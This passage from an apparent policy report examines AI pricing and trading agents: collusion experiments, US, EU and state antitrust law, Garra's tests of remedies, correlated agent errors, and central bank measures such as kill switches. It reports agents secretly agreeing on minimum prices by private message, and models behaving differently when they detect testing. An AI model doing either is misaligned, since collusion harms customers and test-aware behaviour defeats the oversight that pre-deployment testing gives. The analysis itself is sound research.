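Two of the better-documented cases involve Robinhood's customers and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic ran four versions of its staff market, two with only its Opus model and two with both Opus and the smaller Haiku. The participants met in person to swap their goods.

Financial firms seem to be moving more slowly. The Bank of England told Parliament in a 2026 letter that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). But the Bank expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, because many firms planned to expand their use.

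There is less public evidence of LLMs setting prices. Jain and Kiran (2025) write in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* that companies already use LLMs to adjust prices in real time, but give no examples. Most of the legal disputes so far concern other, well-established pricing software, such as RealPage's, which recommends rents to American landlords.

### When agents can message each other

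Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents fixed prices. Between three and eight agents competed in a Bertrand game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they quickly began to collude. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

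Anthropic also ran the game without any direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but that is less certain, because sellers of the same good also end up charging the same price when they compete hard, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

No people played the game, so its results cannot show whether agents form cartels more readily than people do. The human groups in Lee and Hoffman's experiment also tried to raise prices once they could text each other.

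### What price-fixing law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies only if competitors have agreed with each other. A firm that sees a rival's price on a website and decides on its own not to undercut it does not break this law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal whatever their effects. Lawyers call this the per se rule, and people who make such agreements can go to prison. Courts judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

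Cases about shared pricing software can fall under either rule. Lawyers picture them as a wheel, with the software supplier as the hub, its contracts with each firm as the spokes, and an agreement among the firms as the rim. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 14, 2026, Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that these cases depend on whether the firms have such an agreement. If competitors understood that the software would use their private data to set each other's prices, and took part on that basis, the per se rule can apply.

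Courts have reached different results. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a case against the software company Yardi to proceed under the per se rule. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

Glad also considered cases where the hub is an LLM. Suppose two competitors give the same model private data about their prices or capacity, and both follow its recommendations. If each knows that its data will shape the other's recommendations, they may have an illegal agreement. Glad noted that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so even a general-purpose model could become a hub.

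This resembles Cao and Hu's theoretical market, in which a provider raises prices by retraining its LLM on the sellers' results. But the sellers in that model don't need to know anything about each other, and without that knowledge there may be no agreement to prosecute. The table shows roughly where American law stands.

| Situation | Position under US cartel law |
|---|---|
| Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal per se, with criminal charges possible |
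| Competitors knowingly pool private data in a shared pricing tool | Depends on whether they agreed with each other; courts have differed |
| Agents of separate firms agree on prices in messages their owners never read | Untested |
| Agents of separate firms keep prices high by watching public prices | Generally lawful |

Criminal cases would test these boundaries, but there have been very few. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* notes that the Justice Department has not yet brought one over an algorithmic pricing tool. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* cites a 2015 case that involved pricing algorithms, but its facts were quite different from those of the recent disputes, and it ended in a plea deal.

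### New rules for pricing software

The Justice Department has relied on civil cases instead. In November 2025 it settled with RealPage. Under the settlement, the company may base its rent recommendations only on rental data that is at least 12 months old, and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies. Glad stressed that the settlement bans neither the software nor algorithmic pricing in general.

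The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also considering new guidance for companies on collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing. They began a public inquiry in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The new guidance would replace guidelines from 2000 that the agencies had withdrawn.

States have gone further. Since January 1, 2026, California has banned the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an anticompetitive agreement. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that the term covers any technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. An LLM that two sellers use to track each other's public prices could qualify. But using one is illegal only if the sellers have an agreement, or if someone coerces another person into following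 the recommended price. The law is also meant to make it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

Connecticut bans one kind of tool, and only in the rental market. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) reports that nobody in the state may use a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels, and that New York has a similar law.

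Other state laws address a different problem, which is sellers tailoring prices to individual customers. New York requires companies to disclose some algorithmic pricing, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* reports that New York lawmakers are considering replacing the disclosure requirement with a broader ban. Telling customers that an algorithm set a price would do little to stop two AI sellers from keeping prices high.

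The European Union's cartel ban covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors can break it through informal coordination, such as sharing their pricing plans. But a firm may still adapt to what it sees its rivals do. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

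Glad argues that people remain responsible. Their responsibility depends on whether they knowingly used a system to do what they could not lawfully do directly, not on who wrote the code. A company cannot excuse itself by blaming the model or citing its lawyers' approval of the tool. Engineers and product managers may also face charges if their own conduct breaks the law.

This leaves open what happens when nobody knew the agents were coordinating. Suppose two firms each tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agents agree on a minimum price in messages that no person reads. The messages look like a cartel's, but neither firm decided to join one. Glad raised the possibility of agents coordinating, but only on behalf of people already conspiring. A firm that read the messages and left its agent running would have a much weaker excuse.

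Glad expects AI to make cartels easier to detect because every query to an LLM pricing assistant leaves a log. Employees are also more likely to know how the tool works than to know about a secret meeting, and any of them could report the collusion. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about bid-rigging in online used-car auctions.

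This is a good reason to apply existing law to agreements and shared private data. It helps less when separate agents raise prices without either, even though customers still pay more. In a presentation at the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) argued that rules for people may not suit AI, because investigators look for communication or shared intent and AI may collude without them.

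Lawmakers still have reasons to hesitate before banning such prices. People may lawfully keep prices high by watching their competitors, so a stricter rule for AI would treat the same conduct differently depending on whether a person or an AI set the price. A regulator would also have to decide what price is too high, which is hard outside the laboratory because costs and demand are uncertain. And some of the high prices in the experiments seemed too fragile to last.

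### Can regulators control prices through prompts?

Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose the prompts they use for pricing, and regulators to explain when similar prompts could make firms liable. They base this on a small experiment in which two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two products. When the prompt used words like "dominate" and "undercut", the agents partly specialised in different products after five rounds. When it emphasised efficiency, they split the market completely after two rounds.

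The result suggests that a harmless-looking prompt can reduce competition, but the evidence is weak because each version ran for only ten rounds and Jain and Kiran do not report costs, prices or profits. Specialising can also be efficient if each firm is better at making one of the products.

Disclosing prompts could help investigators find an instruction to collude, but it would be much less useful for judging ordinary prompts. Neither of the two prompts in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* mentions collusion, yet their wording changed prices considerably. The effect also depends on the model, so regulators could not simply keep a list of safe and unsafe prompts.

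For example, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same market, where the Nash price is $1.47, and found lower prices. With the first prompt, which told agents not to undermine profitability, prices averaged $1.73. With the second, which noted that lower prices usually sell more, they averaged $1.40, slightly below the Nash price.

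### Three remedies in one market

Garra then tested three ways to lower prices. The simplest was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market.

The second remedy imitated the threat of paying damages. A program kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged relative to the Nash price. In each period, it multiplied this total by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. If a seller earns $30, has a total of $20 against it, and faces a 10% chance of detection, its agent sees a profit of $28, with no explanation of the deduction.

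For the third remedy, Garra added another seller, which chose a random price around $1.47 each period. This lowered the Nash price for the two AI sellers to $1.38. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, with seven runs for each prompt and remedy.

| Remedy | Price, first prompt | Price, second prompt | Nash price | First-prompt runs above Nash, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
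| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 | 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 | 6 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 | 3 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 | 0 |

With the first prompt, the warning removed more than half of the gap between the average price and the Nash price, and the expected damages removed most of it. A small deduction was enough, averaging about 5% of pre-deduction profit in the last 50 periods. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that the agents had recognised the hidden regulator.

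Under the second prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it. This may be chance, since there were only seven runs, all with one model. Garra's main statistical tests also compare the two prompts, not the remedies, so the ranking of the remedies is tentative.

Expected damages would be hard to copy outside the laboratory. A regulator would need to know the Nash price to calculate the deduction. It would also be penalising sellers for high prices alone, which cartel law does not allow. Companies usually pay real damages years later, whereas in Garra's experiment the deduction lowered the agents' profit straight away, so they could adjust.

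The third seller had the largest effect, but any additional competitor tends to lower prices, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from disrupting the other two. Garra adds that pushing prices below the Nash level is not necessarily a good aim for a regulator. Policies that help new firms enter a market would be more realistic than a government-run seller that sets random prices.

Other models may respond differently to the same remedies. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, an instruction to avoid collusion was enough to push GPT-5-mini's price far below the Nash level. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the effects of supervising pricing agents while they work also vary across models.

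### Limiting what agents see, and testing them first

Firms could also hide rivals' prices from their agents. Doing so lowered prices in the markets that Bichler and colleagues studied. The RealPage settlement instead restricts private data, but the agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high using information that is often public in real markets.

Firms usually can't hide prices from competitors without also hiding them from customers, so a restriction would have to apply to the agent's inputs. A firm has little reason to adopt such a restriction voluntarily if it expects to earn less as a result. A regulator could require it, but would then have to check what every pricing agent reads.

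Testing agents in a simulated market before release is more practical. Jain and Kiran propose that firms run their pricing agents with several versions of the prompt and look for signs of coordination. This need not be expensive, since Garra's experiments cost about $100 in model fees.

The experiments suggest that a firm should test its agents with the exact prompt and model it plans to deploy, since small changes to either can alter the result. It should repeat each test and include rivals that run on other models or undercut aggressively, because a test with only copies of one model reveals little about a mixed market. Such tests could also save the firm money by exposing behavior like that of the GPT-5.4 traders that held out for one more cent until trading closed, or the Gemini sellers that raised prices and let their rivals collect most of the gains.

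However, a good test result does not guarantee the same behavior in a real market. An agent that charges 10% above the Nash price in a simulated market may charge more or less in a real one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites evidence that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as passing.

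### Why accurate traders can make a less accurate market

Even without collusion, prices in a financial market of accurate traders can be badly wrong if the traders all make the same errors.

Suppose 100 people estimate what a share is worth. Each is typically wrong by $20, but their errors are unrelated, so most of them cancel out and the average is typically wrong by only $2. Now suppose 100 AI agents are typically wrong by only $5, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If s is the typical individual error, r the correlation and n the number of traders, the typical error of the average is:

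s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

As a group, the agents have an error of about $4.50, more than twice the human group's error, even though each agent is four times as accurate as each person.

People's errors are correlated, as their bubbles show. If the correlation were just 0.1, the average of their estimates would typically be wrong by about $6.60, and the agents would do better. To know whether AI traders make prices more accurate, a regulator therefore needs to know how similar their errors are, as well as how large.

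Agents seem to make very similar errors. In the study by Ross and colleagues, more capable models traded more alike. Outside markets, Anthropic found that when 30 agents running on one model started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

Agents that behave this similarly can overwhelm a shared system. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Similarly, if agents all tried to sell in a falling market, they could run out of buyers. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments but less than people do, because they will have different information and run on different companies' models.

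Rules that stabilize trading by one kind of AI may fail with another. Researchers interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) doubt that LLMs and Q-learning programs would react the same way to swing pricing, a rule that makes investors who leave a fund pay the trading costs they cause. They want stress tests that measure how different AI systems behave in groups.

### Speculators that learn to create bubbles

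AI traders can also learn to limit competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning programs, not LLMs, to simulate speculators with private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

They did so in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the programs could treat an unusual price as a sign that another program had stopped cooperating, and respond by trading aggressively. When there was a lot, they gave up too early on aggressive strategies that had done badly by chance. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The pricing experiments raise the same question of whether agents are colluding or failing to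 compete.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes what can happen when such programs also plan ahead. The market includes trend followers, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. Suppose a share is worth $50. A few informed speculators buy together and push the price to $60. Trend followers then buy too and push it to $75, and the speculators sell to them before the price collapses. The same scheme can work in reverse, with the price falling too far and then recovering.

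This scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is high, each speculator would gain by selling before the others. And if one refuses to take part at the start and no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish it. In the simulations, when there was enough trend-following, the programs overcame both problems without communicating and settled on strategies that created bubbles and then burst them.

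This does not show that LLM agents would do the same, since these programs trained specifically for the simulated market. LLMs could just as easily be the victims, because these speculators exploit trend-following, and many LLMs followed trends in the forecasting and trading experiments. Prompting LLMs not to follow trends, which shrank bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, might protect them somewhat.

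Goldstein argues that simulations like these transfer to real markets better than human experiments do. He has a point about the traders, since the same kind of program could trade real shares, while students in a laboratory are not professional investors. But the rest of the market is still simulated, and the result depends on how strongly the simulated investors follow trends. Goldstein also notes that early theoretical work suggests people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

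### What central banks are doing

In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this and said it was running simulations focused on herding that could worsen sell-offs, as Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports. If "herding" means only that agents copy each other, these tests could miss agents that independently react in the same way.

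In a speech in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's policy committee warned that agents reacting to similar information could increase volatility and make it harder to buy and sell.

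One possible response is a kill switch, which shuts off trading agents in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering them. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier considers both kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, partly an illusion. Switching off agents removes buyers as well as sellers, and traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it starts.

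Regulators may also have to act faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could make crises quicker and more severe. They propose that authorities develop their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. However, agents could learn to rely on this lending and take larger risks.

### Separate markets for agents

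Brunnermeier proposes dividing financial markets so that some trading stays with people. He worries that AI agents may learn to predict people while people cannot understand or predict the agents. The human market would be a fallback if trading between agents broke down. He presents this as preparation for an extreme case, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how easily money and shocks can pass between them and the human economy. They expect current trends to produce an unplanned economy closely connected to the human one, and argue for designing agent economies deliberately instead. They suggest, for example, giving every user's agent the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources,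 so that people with more money or better agents do not automatically get the most.

Splitting humans and agents into separate markets leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each, which can make prices jump more when someone places a large order. Separation also works only if people cannot secretly use agents in the human market. Agents can still collude or miss good trades in their own market, so its designers would need rules that suit LLMs. Some of the auction experiments offer a starting point, since several older models bid more accurately in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones.
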